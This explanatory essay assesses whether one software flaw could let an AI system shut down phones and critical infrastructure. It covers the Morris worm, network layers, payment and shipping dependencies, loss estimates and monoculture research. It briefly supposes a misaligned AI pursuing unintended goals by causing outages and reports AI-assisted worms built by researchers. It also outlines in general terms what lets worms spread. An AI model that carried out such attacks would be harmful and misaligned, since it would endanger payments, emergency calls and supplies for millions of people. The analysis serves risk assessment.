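# Could one software flaw let an AI system shut down the world's phones and critical digital infrastructure?

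## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Phones, phone networks and the online services behind them all run on software, and software contains errors. Most errors do little harm, but a few let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Millions of machines run the same programs, so they share the same errors. This is the basis for the claim that an AI system could cause a catastrophe by using one such error to shut down phone networks around the world, along with the payments, emergency calls and deliveries that rely on them. In some versions of the claim, a human attacker directs the AI system. In others, the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

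Writers who warn of such a collapse expect different things to fail. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, describe automated attacks on thousands of systems at once that set off further failures across connected infrastructure. *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse*, a 2026 article in BBC Science Focus magazine, goes further and warns in its headline that "there may only be months to stop it". It was published after Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, which raised the worry that attackers would soon have an equally capable model. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, counters in the same article that "someone would only crash the internet if they wanted to do that." He expects most attackers to go after money, though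 he thinks certain states would use such a model against other countries.

Bentley's reply is about motive, but the alarm also assumes a lot about how software fails. Those assumptions are easiest to see by looking at a program from 1988.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program onto the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. By the next morning it was running on machines at NASA, MIT, Berkeley and many other places. Spafford (1988) analyzed it within the month in *The Internet Worm Program* and classed it as a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help.

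The worm could enter a computer through sendmail, a program that routed email. Sendmail had a debugging feature that let testers run commands through it, and many sites left the feature switched on. That was a flaw, an error in software or its configuration that makes a system behave in a way its makers did not intend. Because an outsider could use it to run commands on somebody else's computer, it was also a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use to crash, read or control a system. The worm used a second vulnerability in fingerd, a program that answered requests for information about users and did not check the length of the data it received.

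To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a method that works against a particular target. The Morris worm could infect two makes of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, and both had the fingerd error, but Morris's exploit for it worked only on the VAX. On a Sun, the same message crashed the program. Spafford observed fifteen years later, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, that a working Sun version would have taken a few hours to write.

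The worm's other two methods needed no software error. It guessed passwords, and at some sites it broke more than half of them. It also used lists of "trusted" machines, which researchers kept so that they could move between computers without typing a password.

Programmers at Berkeley had a preliminary patch for sendmail, a software change to remove the flaw, within twelve hours. Until then the flaw was what is now called a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has released a fix. That afternoon staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected computers with the patched sendmail, because it could still get in through fingerd. If sendmail had been the only way in, the patch would have stopped the worm on those machines. In 2026 University of Toronto researchers built a prototype AI-driven worm that relied on a similar mixture of known flaws,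 weak passwords and careless set-ups.

Nobody knows how many computers Morris's worm infected. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the usual figure of 6,000 comes from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. By either estimate, at least nine in ten computers on the internet were not infected. Most sites removed the worm within two days, and it did no permanent damage.

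### The layers between a phone and a service

GAO also noted that the 1988 worm travelled over the network without infecting the communications equipment that linked the computers. Phone systems have the same kind of separation between the connected devices and the equipment that links them, but with more layers.

Suppose someone pays for a taxi by phone. An app prepares the payment and hands it to the operating system, usually Android or Apple's iOS, which runs everything the owner sees. The operating system passes it to the baseband, a separate processor that runs its own software and handles the cellular radio. The baseband sends it to a nearby mast, part of the radio network. From there it goes to the core network, the operator's central systems, which identify the subscriber and route calls and data. The core sends it over the internet to a cloud service, here the payment company's computers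 in a data centre, and the answer comes back the same way.

A break in any layer stops the payment, but its other effects depend on the layer. If one app breaks, the other apps still work. If the baseband fails, the phone can still use Wi-Fi. If an operator's core network fails, all its subscribers lose service even though nothing is wrong with their phones. If a cloud service goes down, ordinary calls still connect.

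Different companies write the software in these layers, so one flaw normally sits in only one of them. In September 2026 the security company Calif demonstrated a worm, built with the help of AI, that spread through calls in the messaging app WeChat. TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* reported that it took over the victim's account while the phone was still ringing. This did not give it control of the whole phone. Calif said other flaws it had found could extend the attack to the whole device, but it has not published how to combine them, and WeChat's owner has blocked the original attack.

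### Disabling, controlling and failing together

Disabling a system means stopping it from doing its job, whether or not the attacker gains control of it. Squirting glue into a front-door lock disables it, whereas a burglar with a copied key controls the lock while it still works, so the owner may notice nothing.

Morris's worm took control of computers and then disabled some of them, apparently as a side effect. It destroyed no files, but copies piled up on a machine until nothing else could run. Spafford attributed this mainly to the worm's design, in which one copy in seven never checked whether another was already there.

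A worm needs control of each machine it infects, because that machine has to run the code that attacks the next one. A flaw that only crashes its target doesn't give that control, so the attacker must send the harmful message to every target directly or find a central system that will pass it on. Even a worm that gains control can't keep spreading from machines it disables too early.

There are also two ways for many systems to fail at once. The first is common-mode failure, in which systems fail together because they share a flaw. If a builder puts the same faulty boiler in every house on a street, the boilers can all fail on the first night of hard frost, even though no house has affected another. A software monoculture, a population of machines that mostly run the same software, is exposed to this kind of failure. The second is through a single point of failure, one component whose failure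 stops everything that depends on it. If the boilers are sound but a single gas main feeds the street, a break in the main cuts off heat to every house. Repairing the main restores heat to the whole street, while faulty boilers have to be fixed house by house.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes common-mode failure from a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. The two can happen together, but several services failing at once does not by itself show that one caused the others to fail.

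### Three strengths of the claim

"Shutting down the world's phones" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be worth very little for the next.

The weakest version of the claim is that a national outage lasting some hours can happen, with or without AI. One well-documented case is enough to show this, even if the outage was an accident. If a technician's mistake can stop a national operator's service, someone with the same access could stop it by making the same change on purpose.

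The claim that an outage could last for days across several countries is harder to support. National operators run separate core networks, often with equipment from different suppliers, so anyone who makes this claim has to name something the operators or their customers share, such as a phone operating system or a cloud provider. They also have to explain why engineers would need days to restore service. Accidents like the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which grounded flights and made hospitals cancel surgery in 2024, are useful but limited evidence, because an attacker, unlike a company trying to undo its own mistake, may strike again after the repair.

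The strongest version of the claim is a worldwide outage that lasts for weeks at least. No such outage has happened, so no incident report can establish the claim, and the case for it has to be built from separate pieces of evidence. The lack of a precedent is also only weak evidence against it. Before the Morris worm of November 1988, nobody had seen a malicious worm of that kind spread widely, and the internet has since grown from 60,000 computers to billions of devices, by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's figures. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a failure to recover within some period of observation does not show that the loss is permanent, and that the harm depends on which functions stop, for how long, and what people can use instead.

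### The premises

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine a narrower danger, a worm that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data. They argue that the hard part is what they call an elite exploit, which must spread without any user action, run with high privileges (permission to change almost anything on the machine) and work against widely used software. A lasting worldwide phone outage from one shared flaw would require a similar exploit and several other conditions.

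1. Most of the systems share the flaw. About three-quarters of internet computers in 1988 ran some form of the UNIX operating system, yet the worm could infect only two makes. At the University of Pennsylvania it made 210 attempts in twelve hours on machines that were not susceptible.

2. An attacker can reach the flaw remotely on those systems. This is where the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted by Fortune (2026), hesitates over the Toronto worm. It spread among deliberately vulnerable targets in a laboratory, whereas companies have monitoring and authentication barriers that could change the result.

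3. Using the flaw disables them. Many serious flaws expose messages or hand over an account and leave the phone working.

4. The failure outruns the response. In 1988 many sites pulled their own computers off the internet, and the US military cut its mail links to the research network for almost a day. Disconnection slowed the worm and the cure alike: a warning that Spafford sent at 8.18 in the morning reached the University of Maryland at nine that night.

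5. Repair is slow. Getting a machine running again and removing its flaw are separate jobs. Most sites had cleaned their computers within two days, but more than a month later, GAO found, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches.

6. Dependent services fail too, and people have no adequate substitute for them.

7. An AI system is able to do all this, and either somebody directs it to or it is inclined to do so itself. Halstead and Righetti likewise keep capability apart from willingness, and estimate the damage separately again. Their attackers are people whom AI helps. A misaligned system acting alone would need some goal that the outage served.

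Evidence for one of these premises does not carry over to the rest, and all seven together can be unlikely even if each is likely. If, purely for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21% (0.8⁷). At 50% each, it would be below 1%.

The real chances would be neither equal nor independent. For example, engineers use phones and cloud services to coordinate repairs, so a wide failure makes a slow repair more likely. An AI system able to find one flaw of this kind could probably find others. The multiplication also covers only one route, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people can infer little about overall risk from blocking one route until someone has examined the alternatives. An attacker who can stop the core networks does not need a flaw in most of the world's phones, and an attacker with four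 ways in, as Morris had, can still use the other three if a patch closes one.

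## What stops when phones or cloud services stop

The sixth premise is that dependent services fail and people have no adequate substitute. It is easier to test than most of the others because power cuts, ransomware and ordinary breakdowns have already left millions of people without phones, payments or airport computers for hours or days.

### How many people depend on phones and the cloud

About 5.8 billion people, some 70% of the world's population, have a mobile subscription, according to *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026), a report by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the network operators' trade association. In 2025, 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device and 3.4 billion did not (GSMA, 2026). A quarter of the population in sub-Saharan Africa used mobile internet on their own device in 2024, compared with more than three-quarters in North America, according to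 GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). Most users go online every day, but many do only one or two things, usually messaging, social media or entertainment. Losing those for a day is a nuisance for most people, so the number of users overstates how many would be harmed.

Mobile money is a better measure of dependence. It lets people without a bank account keep money with a provider, often their phone company, and send it by phone. In *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, Storchi (2026) counted 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, which handled $2.1 trillion that year. Only 593 million were active in a given month, 341 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2024, almost 190 million adults had no formal account other than mobile money.

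No single company runs all mobile money services. Storchi lists 347 of them in 102 countries. Many customers reach their accounts through text menus on basic handsets, which need the operator's network but not a smartphone or an internet connection. Those customers could still pay if a flaw disabled Android phones, but they would lose access to their money if the operator's core network failed.

India has gone furthest in moving everyday payments onto phones. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) transfers money between bank accounts within seconds, usually through a smartphone app. Indians made 24.72 billion UPI payments in November 2026, about 824 million a day, according to the Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026). Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), citing central bank data,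 reported that UPI carried 86.7% of all payments in India by number in the first half of the year, but only 9.6% by value. The average UPI payment was about 1,300 rupees, less than $20. A separate system for large transfers carried 68.3% of the value. If every phone in India failed, most of the money could in principle keep moving, but most payments would stop, and people buying food and bus tickets would be worst affected.

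People also need their phones to reach money they keep elsewhere. In Sweden the usual way to log in to a bank, sign a contract or approve a payment is BankID, an electronic identity that most people carry as an app. BankID reports over 8.6 million users and 7.6 billion uses in 2024, which is more than two per user per day. It was available 99.99% of the time that year, so it was down for less than an hour. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, still considers the arrangement fragile. According to its *Payments Report 2025* (2025), BankID is the only Swedish electronic identity that can authorise payments, and its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) warns that many people have become "very dependent on a single commercial operator". The government planned to launch a state alternative on 1 December 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden to launch government eID in December 2026*. Norway has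 a scheme of the same name, with 4.7 million users in a population of 5.6 million, according to the FIDO Alliance's *NFC based IDV with liveness delivers zero fraud*.

Elsewhere, regulators are ending banks' practice of sending login codes by text message because criminals learned to intercept the codes. Banks in the United Arab Emirates had to drop text and email codes by the end of March 2026 and moved their customers to codes inside the bank's app, according to the Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026). Singapore's main banks began a similar change in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Countries phasing out SMS OTPs for online banking security*. The change makes fraud harder, but it also makes customers depend less on the operator's network and more on one particular phone. A text message needs the network but will arrive on any handset with the customer's SIM card, even an old one. An app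 can use Wi-Fi when the network is down, but it works only on the phone where the customer set it up.

The apps run on computers that cloud providers rent out in their data centres. Amazon took 26% of the world's spending on these services in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was 61%, down from 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), because newer companies that rent out computers for AI have grown quickly.

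These are shares of spending, so a 26% share does not mean that one flaw would stop 26% of the world's online services. A company training AI models may spend more on cloud computing in a week than a hospital spends on running its booking system in a decade. Providers also divide their data centres into regions and try to stop a failure in one from spreading to others. The separation is imperfect, and in October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia region interrupted apps and websites in many countries.

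### Paying at a market stall

When a customer buys vegetables from a stall in Pune and pays with UPI, the payment takes a few seconds and passes through at least five organisations.

| Step | What has to work | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer scans the stall's printed code and types the amount | The phone and the payment app | Somebody else's phone, a card or cash |
| The phone sends the request | The mobile operator's data network | Wi-Fi, if there is any nearby |
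| The app company passes the request on | Its own servers or a cloud provider's | A different UPI app for the same bank account |
| A central switch routes the request to the right banks | The computers of the National Payments Corporation of India | None within UPI; a card or cash |
| The customer's bank checks the PIN and takes the money | The bank's computers | An account at another bank |
| The stallholder's bank adds the money and confirms it | The bank's computers, and the stallholder's phone or a small speaker with its own SIM card | The stallholder trusts the customer's screen and checks later |

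Most payment fallbacks cover a failure at one company. If one app stops working, the customer can open another, and if one bank is down, the customer can use an account at a second bank, but neither helps if the customer's phone will not start. If the same flaw has disabled every phone of that type nearby, there may be nobody to borrow from either. Customers can still use cards and cash, but many stalls have no card terminal, and portable terminals often use the same mobile networks as the phones.

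The central switch is a single point of failure for UPI. On 12 April 2025, payments failed across India for several hours, and changing apps did not help. The National Payments Corporation found that some banks had flooded the switch with repeated status checks on earlier payments. No attacker was involved. Engineers restored the service the same day, which suggests that such a fault is severe but short, at least when nobody is working to prolong it.

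When a bank uses in-app approval, an online purchase needs the customer's phone even if they are shopping on a computer. According to Gulf News' *UAE phases out SMS OTPs*, the bank sends a notification, and the customer opens the app, confirms their identity with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and approves the payment. If the phone is dead, the payment will not go through, even if the shop's website, the computer and the bank are all working. Some banks keep a second method, such as a separate code-generating device or a call to a branch, but they plan its capacity for customers who have lost a phone. A branch that handles twenty such calls a day could not handle every customer at once.

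### Moving a container

Goods also depend on phones and cloud services, but a shipment that takes weeks can withstand delays that a payment can't. One example is a container of bicycle parts going from a factory near Shanghai to a warehouse in the Netherlands.

The exporter first books space on a ship, normally through the shipping line's website or a forwarding company whose computers exchange messages with the line's. If those systems are down, the exporter can telephone or email the line's local office. Maersk's staff did roughly this in 2017, taking bookings through WhatsApp and private email accounts after the NotPetya worm wiped the company's computers. These workarounds relied on phones and cloud services that the worm had not affected.

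A lorry then takes the container to the port. The driver usually has a booked arrival time, received by phone. At the gate, cameras read the container's number and the terminal's software checks it against the booking. Staff can do this with paper and a radio, but far more slowly, and queues build up within hours. International rules also forbid the terminal from loading a container without its verified weight, and the European Union requires cargo details at least 24 hours before loading for containers bound for its ports. Officials have back-up procedures for when their own computers fail, but these can only keep urgent cargo moving, not handle the usual volume.

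Inside the terminal, software decides where each container stands in the yard and where it goes on the ship. This step is the hardest to do by hand if the software fails. Workers could once run a small yard from a wall chart, but a large modern terminal stacks tens of thousands of containers, and without the software nobody knows where each one is. At some of Rotterdam's terminals, driverless vehicles carry the containers to and from the quay, so there are no drivers to take over.

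At sea, the container hardly depends on phones or the cloud. The ship has its own radar, charts and engineers, and the voyage takes a month or more. A two-day outage mid-voyage might not affect the delivery date.

The shipment depends on online systems again when it reaches the destination port. Before a lorry can collect the container, the shipping line has to release it, customs has to clear it and the haulage company has to notify the terminal, all of which normally happens online. The bill of lading, which proves who owns the goods, is still on paper in most cases, which is slow but would help in an outage. The driver then follows a phone's directions to the warehouse, where workers book the goods in with handheld scanners. Without these devices, the driver can manage with a map and a signature on paper, but a warehouse that relies on software to locate its stock has the same difficulty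 as the terminal.

In November 2023 the Dubai-based port operator DP World found intruders in its Australian network and disconnected its terminals in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle from the internet. Cranes could still unload ships, but lorries could not collect the containers. When the terminals reopened about three days later, roughly 30,000 containers were waiting, and the company needed about another week to clear them. Shops did not run empty because most importers hold more than three days' stock. A three-week outage could have caused shortages, especially of medicines, fresh food and parts that factories order to arrive just before they need them.

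### How a failure crosses into other sectors

Whether trouble spreads from one system to the next depends a good deal on how much slack there is between them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws on research into financial crises and complex systems, where tight coupling, meaning very little slack, lets a small disturbance grow into a large one. The bicycle parts had weeks of slack, while a mobile phone mast has only until its battery runs out, usually a few hours at most.

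The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 emptied many of those batteries. At 12.33 Spanish time, both countries lost power across almost the whole mainland. A panel of experts set up by Europe's grid operators traced the collapse to a rise in voltage that made power plants disconnect one after another, and found no cyberattack. Some phones kept working at first. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw internet traffic in Portugal fall by about half straight away and by about 90% over the next five hours. In Spain the drop was about 60% at first and later about 80%. Part of the immediate fall came from home routers and office computers losing power. The further decline, which came when people most wanted news, fits with batteries running down at the masts.

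Internet service also suffered in Morocco, which had not lost power. Orange, a mobile operator there, told customers that the power cut in Spain and Portugal had affected its international connections. In the two countries, traffic lights went out, card terminals stopped working and rescuers had to help some 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Hospitals ran on generators. Portugal's grid was back around midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning, and phone service followed.

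This is good evidence that a power failure takes phone networks down within hours, but much weaker evidence that a phone failure would cut power, which the claim depends on. Grid operators generally have their own battery-backed communication lines between control rooms and substations, so that they can restart a dead grid without the public phone network. A phone outage would make it harder to call in repair crews and warn customers, but it would not by itself cause a blackout. Payments are more vulnerable to a phone outage. When the Canadian operator Rogers lost its network in July 2022, debit card payments failed across the country, even for customers of other phone companies, because the national debit system relied on Rogers for its connections.

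A failure at a shared supplier can disrupt organisations that have no direct connection. On the night of 19 September 2025, attackers hit Collins Aerospace, whose software lets several airlines share the same check-in desks and boarding gates. The attack affected airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. The EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. Staff wrote boarding passes and luggage labels by hand or used laptops. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures scheduled for the following Monday, while Heathrow kept most of its flights.

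British Airways had a back-up system at Heathrow and ran close to normally. Other airlines in the same terminals had long queues, so the difference came from preparation more than from the attack. According to an internal Heathrow memo seen by the BBC, more than a thousand computers might have been corrupted, and staff had to repair most of them in person. This slowed the recovery and is relevant to the fifth premise. Collins had also rebuilt and restarted its systems before discovering that the attackers were still inside. Some airports needed more than a week to recover, but air travel as a whole continued because hundreds of other European airports either did not use the product or had another way of checking passengers in.

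Banks depend on each other more closely than airports do. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee estimated what would happen if an attack stopped one of the five most active American banks from sending payments for a day. The attacked bank could still receive money, so it would drain cash from the others. The researchers took each day's records from Fedwire, the system through which US banks pay each other, removed the attacked bank's outgoing payments, and calculated how much money every other bank would have had left by the evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far below their usual level.

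On average, banks holding 38% of the assets in the rest of the network were impaired. That figure assumes the other banks notice nothing and keep paying as normal. If they become nervous and hold on to their cash instead, the missing payments can exceed two and a half times the US economy's daily output. The researchers also found that smaller banks could cause serious trouble for other banks if several failed together, for instance because they used the same technology supplier.

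An "impaired" bank here is one that is short of cash at the end of one day. It would not necessarily close or turn customers away. The Federal Reserve could lend to banks that were short, and it can keep Fedwire open late to give a damaged bank more time. The calculation leaves out that help, so it measures how much help the Federal Reserve would have to provide and how quickly. It also assumes that only one bank is hit at first. If a flaw stopped Fedwire, or the cloud provider of several large banks, the initial shortfall would be much larger.

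### What an attack on payments might cost

The London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated the losses from a larger event, a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. Their estimate, published in October 2023, was $3.5 trillion over five years across 107 countries, including about $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

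The $3.5 trillion figure is a weighted average of the losses from three versions of the attack, which range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest to $16 trillion in the most extreme. Since the average is close to the bottom of that range, the mildest version must carry most of the weight. The loss is the difference between expected world output with and without the attack over five years. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the loss is less than 1% of output over that period. That would seriously reduce growth, but it is well short of the collapse that the strongest form of the claim describes.

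Such an estimate depends on the attack succeeding and the disruption lasting. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, has objected that past losses were far smaller. He found that cyber catastrophes since 1998 have caused roughly $300 billion in economic losses in total, adjusted for inflation, which is less than a tenth of the Lloyd's figure for one attack. NotPetya, among the most destructive, cost about $10 billion by the US government's estimate. The accidental CrowdStrike failure of 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the 500 largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses, according to Just Security.

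Johansmeyer also argues that damage from cyberattacks is easier to reverse than physical damage. A flooded factory needs new machines, whereas a wiped computer usually needs a clean copy of its software and somebody to install it. This explains why some frightening attacks have cost less than a moderate hurricane. The argument holds as long as clean copies exist, enough people are available to install them and the attacker has gone. At Collins, the attacker was still present during the first attempt at recovery.

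The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Johansmeyer adds up the losses that people attributed to events at the time, while Lloyd's estimates lost economic growth, including in countries the attack doesn't directly reach. The historical record also contains no case in which a major payments system stopped for weeks, so it cannot show what one would cost. It does show that in more than twenty-five years, attackers have not come near causing a trillion-dollar loss. Anyone who expects one soon has to explain what has changed. More capable AI is the obvious candidate, but it would have to make outages longer as well as more frequent, because most of the cost in the Lloyd's scenario comes from prolonged disruption.

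### Cash, offline cards, roaming and backup power

How long people can manage depends on what they have ready before the outage starts. Cash is the simplest fallback and the only option in the stallholder's table that needs no electricity at the moment of payment. During the Iberian blackout, people could buy food with cash but often could not with a phone alone. Cash machines need power and a network, so people have to rely on the cash they already have at home. In May 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days.

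Mobile-money customers are in a harder position. Storchi counted 11 million active agents in 2025. These are the shopkeepers and kiosk owners who turn cash into electronic money and back. They took in $430 billion in cash that year, so there is normally a lot of cash near their customers. But an agent has to check a customer's balance over the phone network before paying out, so when the network is down, agents can only lend to people they trust.

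Card payments can work offline to some extent. The chip in a card can approve a purchase without asking the bank, and the terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. The bank carries the risk that the customer has no money, so it limits the amount or switches the function off. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, and the country's payments industry set July 2026 as their target for making offline card payments possible for food, medicine and fuel. These payments require a physical card and its PIN, so Swedes who pay only by phone would need to have their cards with them. The state's new electronic identity could help with logging in, as the EU's highest level of trust requires the identity to be stored on a physical object, according to the Riksbank.

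India's UPI payment system has fallbacks for people without a smartphone or a data connection. One version works through ordinary voice calls, so people can still use it when mobile internet fails. Another lets two phones held close together exchange small sums while both are offline, so it works even when the operator's network fails. Neither would help if the phones themselves stopped working.

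National roaming lets customers of a failed operator use a competitor's masts, much as they would use a foreign network abroad. Ukraine's operators introduced it in March 2022, after Russian attacks had damaged masts and power lines, so that people could switch to whichever networks still worked. Canada's operators agreed to help each other in a similar way after the Rogers outage. However, the competitor's network normally has to check with the customer's own core network before accepting the phone. Roaming can therefore work when only masts have failed, but if the core has failed, the phone may get nothing except emergency calls. An operator with room for its own ten million customers also cannot suddenly serve twenty million at the usual speed.

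The cheapest protection against a single operator's failure is a second SIM from a competitor. Many modern phones can hold two, and the second SIM does not depend on the failed operator's core network. Hospitals, card terminals and ambulance services can likewise use two connections, as long as somebody checks that they don't share a cable or supplier. Canada's debit system had no such backup in 2022, and its operator, Interac, said after that year's outage that it would add another supplier.

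Backup power protects against power cuts like the one in Spain and Portugal. Large data centres usually keep diesel for a day or more and hospitals have generators, but fitting every mast with bigger batteries is expensive, and most operators have done it only at important sites. Backup power does not help when the fault is in the software. A mast whose software has crashed carries no calls even with a full battery, and a charged phone cannot approve a payment if it will not start. The useful backups for a software flaw are devices that run different software, such as a basic handset, a battery radio, a bank's code generator or a landline, and fewer households keep those each year.

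## How many devices can share one flaw

The claim's first premise is that most phones, or most of the computers that serve them, are alike enough to have the same flaw. How much people need backups that run different software depends on whether that is true. Security researchers have argued about this premise since at least 2003, when they were worried about Windows.

### The case against a monoculture

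In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned that a flaw in Windows was a flaw in nearly every American home computer, because Windows had 94% of the consumer market. They compared this software monoculture to a farm with a single crop, which one blight can destroy.

Engineers usually protect a service by keeping a spare, such as a second server or generator. This works against random faults because two machines seldom break down at the same moment. It does not work against common-mode failure, in which one cause disables both machines. If both have the same flaw and an attack can reach both, the spare fails too, and only a different kind of machine helps. The seven experts therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government.

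They gave the recent examples of the Nimda and Slammer worms, which they said had spread quickly among Windows machines because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, added that popular software suffers both because attackers prefer a target with many users and because a worm wastes fewer attempts when it can infect most of the machines it tries.

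The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft during the US antitrust case. Some of the proposed remedies, such as making Microsoft offer its Office programs on rival systems, would have helped Microsoft's competitors. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). None of this affects the technical argument, which applies to any widely used software.

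### What the argument leaves out

The first reply was that variety costs more. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange between Geer and Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft, Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on training and spare parts, rather than buying as many types as possible in case one has a design defect. The comparison has looked weaker since 2019, when regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but Aucsmith was right that most organisations would find it expensive to run two kinds of every system.

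Bruce Schneier, a security expert who co-wrote the 2003 report, later criticised it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, patches, antivirus programs and firewalls. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion it could have infected, or 1% at most. Storm favours his argument because it relied largely on people opening emails and links, and a flaw that needed no action by the user would have reached more computers. Even so, these differences between computers are the main reason an operating system's market share is a poor guide to how many machines an attacker can hit.

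Schneier also argued that two operating systems are little better than one, because crop diversity comes from hundreds of varieties and a network with two systems gives an intruder two sets of flaws to try. This is a good argument about break-ins, where one way in may be enough, but it is weaker for outages. If half the phones in a town stop working, people can borrow one that still works.

The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, summarised a workshop he ran on the plan with Ken Birman. The participants thought that most attacks exploited badly chosen settings, and that experts could get one standard set-up right far more easily than thousands of different ones. They accepted that a monoculture was more exposed to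 errors in the software itself. To address this, they proposed automated diversity, in which each copy of a program arranges its memory differently, so that an exploit written for one copy will probably fail on another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with this protection was a sensible defence.

Android and iOS now both randomise memory in this way, but a failed exploit usually still crashes the program. The workshop report says that "systems where availability is crucial are not helped", because the defence turns break-ins into outages. A crash is useless to a spy but might be enough for someone who wants phones to stop working, although most programs restart by themselves.

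### When a phone virus can spread

In *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, Wang, González and colleagues (2009) calculated how common a phone operating system has to be before a virus can spread widely among the phones that run it. The writers discussed above did not address this question.

The researchers began with a mobile operator's anonymised billing records, which listed who contacted whom and which mast each phone used. They used these records to simulate two kinds of virus. One spread by Bluetooth to any compatible phone within ten metres. The other sent itself by multimedia message (MMS) to everyone in the phone's address book, and took two minutes to infect each new phone. The researchers had no access to address books, so they used the list of people each customer had contacted during a month. A virus could infect only phones with the operating system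 it was written for, and the researchers varied that system's share of all phones to see the effect.

Because people move around, the Bluetooth virus eventually reached every phone it could infect. This took several months when those phones made up 1% of all phones, but when they made up 30%, the virus infected 85% of them within hours.

The MMS virus finished spreading within hours, but it could pass only between contacts whose phones ran the same operating system. When few phones run that system, its users form small groups with no links between them, and a virus that starts in one group stays there. As the system's share grows, the groups join up. Wang and colleagues found that this happens abruptly, at a share of about 9.5% of all phones. Above that threshold, one connected group contains a large part of the system's users, and the virus can reach everyone in it.

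An outbreak can keep growing only if each infected phone infects more than one other on average, which roughly explains why there is a threshold. In a network with random links, a threshold of 9.5% corresponds to phones that each have about 10.5 contacts besides the one that infected them (1 ÷ 0.095). At that share, about one of those contacts has a phone the virus can infect. At a smaller share, the outbreak dies out.

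In 2009 smartphones made up less than 5% of all phones, and Symbian, the most common smartphone system, ran on about 3%. The researchers thought these small shares explained why no large outbreak had occurred, and predicted that viruses would become a serious threat once one system's share passed the threshold. Android and iOS both passed it more than a decade ago, but no virus has spread through either in this way.

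A large market share may be necessary for such an outbreak, but it isn't sufficient. The simulated virus could infect every phone with the targeted operating system, and no phone recovered. Real phones run different versions of it, receive patches and restrict what an incoming message can do. The 9.5% figure should therefore be compared with the share of phones that a particular exploit would work on, which is much smaller than the operating system's market share.

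The threshold is also less firm than it looks. *New generation of mobile phone viruses and corresponding countermeasures* (Wang, González and colleagues, 2010) used data on about six million customers to simulate a virus that also sent messages to random numbers. A few of these messages reached suitable phones in otherwise separate groups, which was enough to connect the groups. A virus for an operating system with only a 3% share could then infect more than 70% of suitable phones if each infected phone could send up to a thousand messages. At that share, the virus could not spread at all if the operator limited each phone to fewer than a hundred messages. Group chats, which hardly existed in the original data, probably lower the threshold too, because one message can reach hundreds of people.

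### Today's phones

Android phones accounted for about 72% of the world's mobile web traffic in 2025 and iPhones for about 27%, according to the analytics company StatCounter. Web traffic is an imperfect measure of how many phones are in use, because it leaves out basic handsets and gives more weight to heavy users, but the two operating systems almost certainly run nearly all smartphones.

Android is much less uniform than its share suggests. Google writes the basic system, and then Samsung, Xiaomi and dozens of other makers alter it and add their own programs. Many phones stop receiving new versions after a few years. By Google's count in December 2025, no version of Android ran on more than about a fifth of devices. Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, and in June 2025 it said 82% of iPhones had iOS 18, then the current version.

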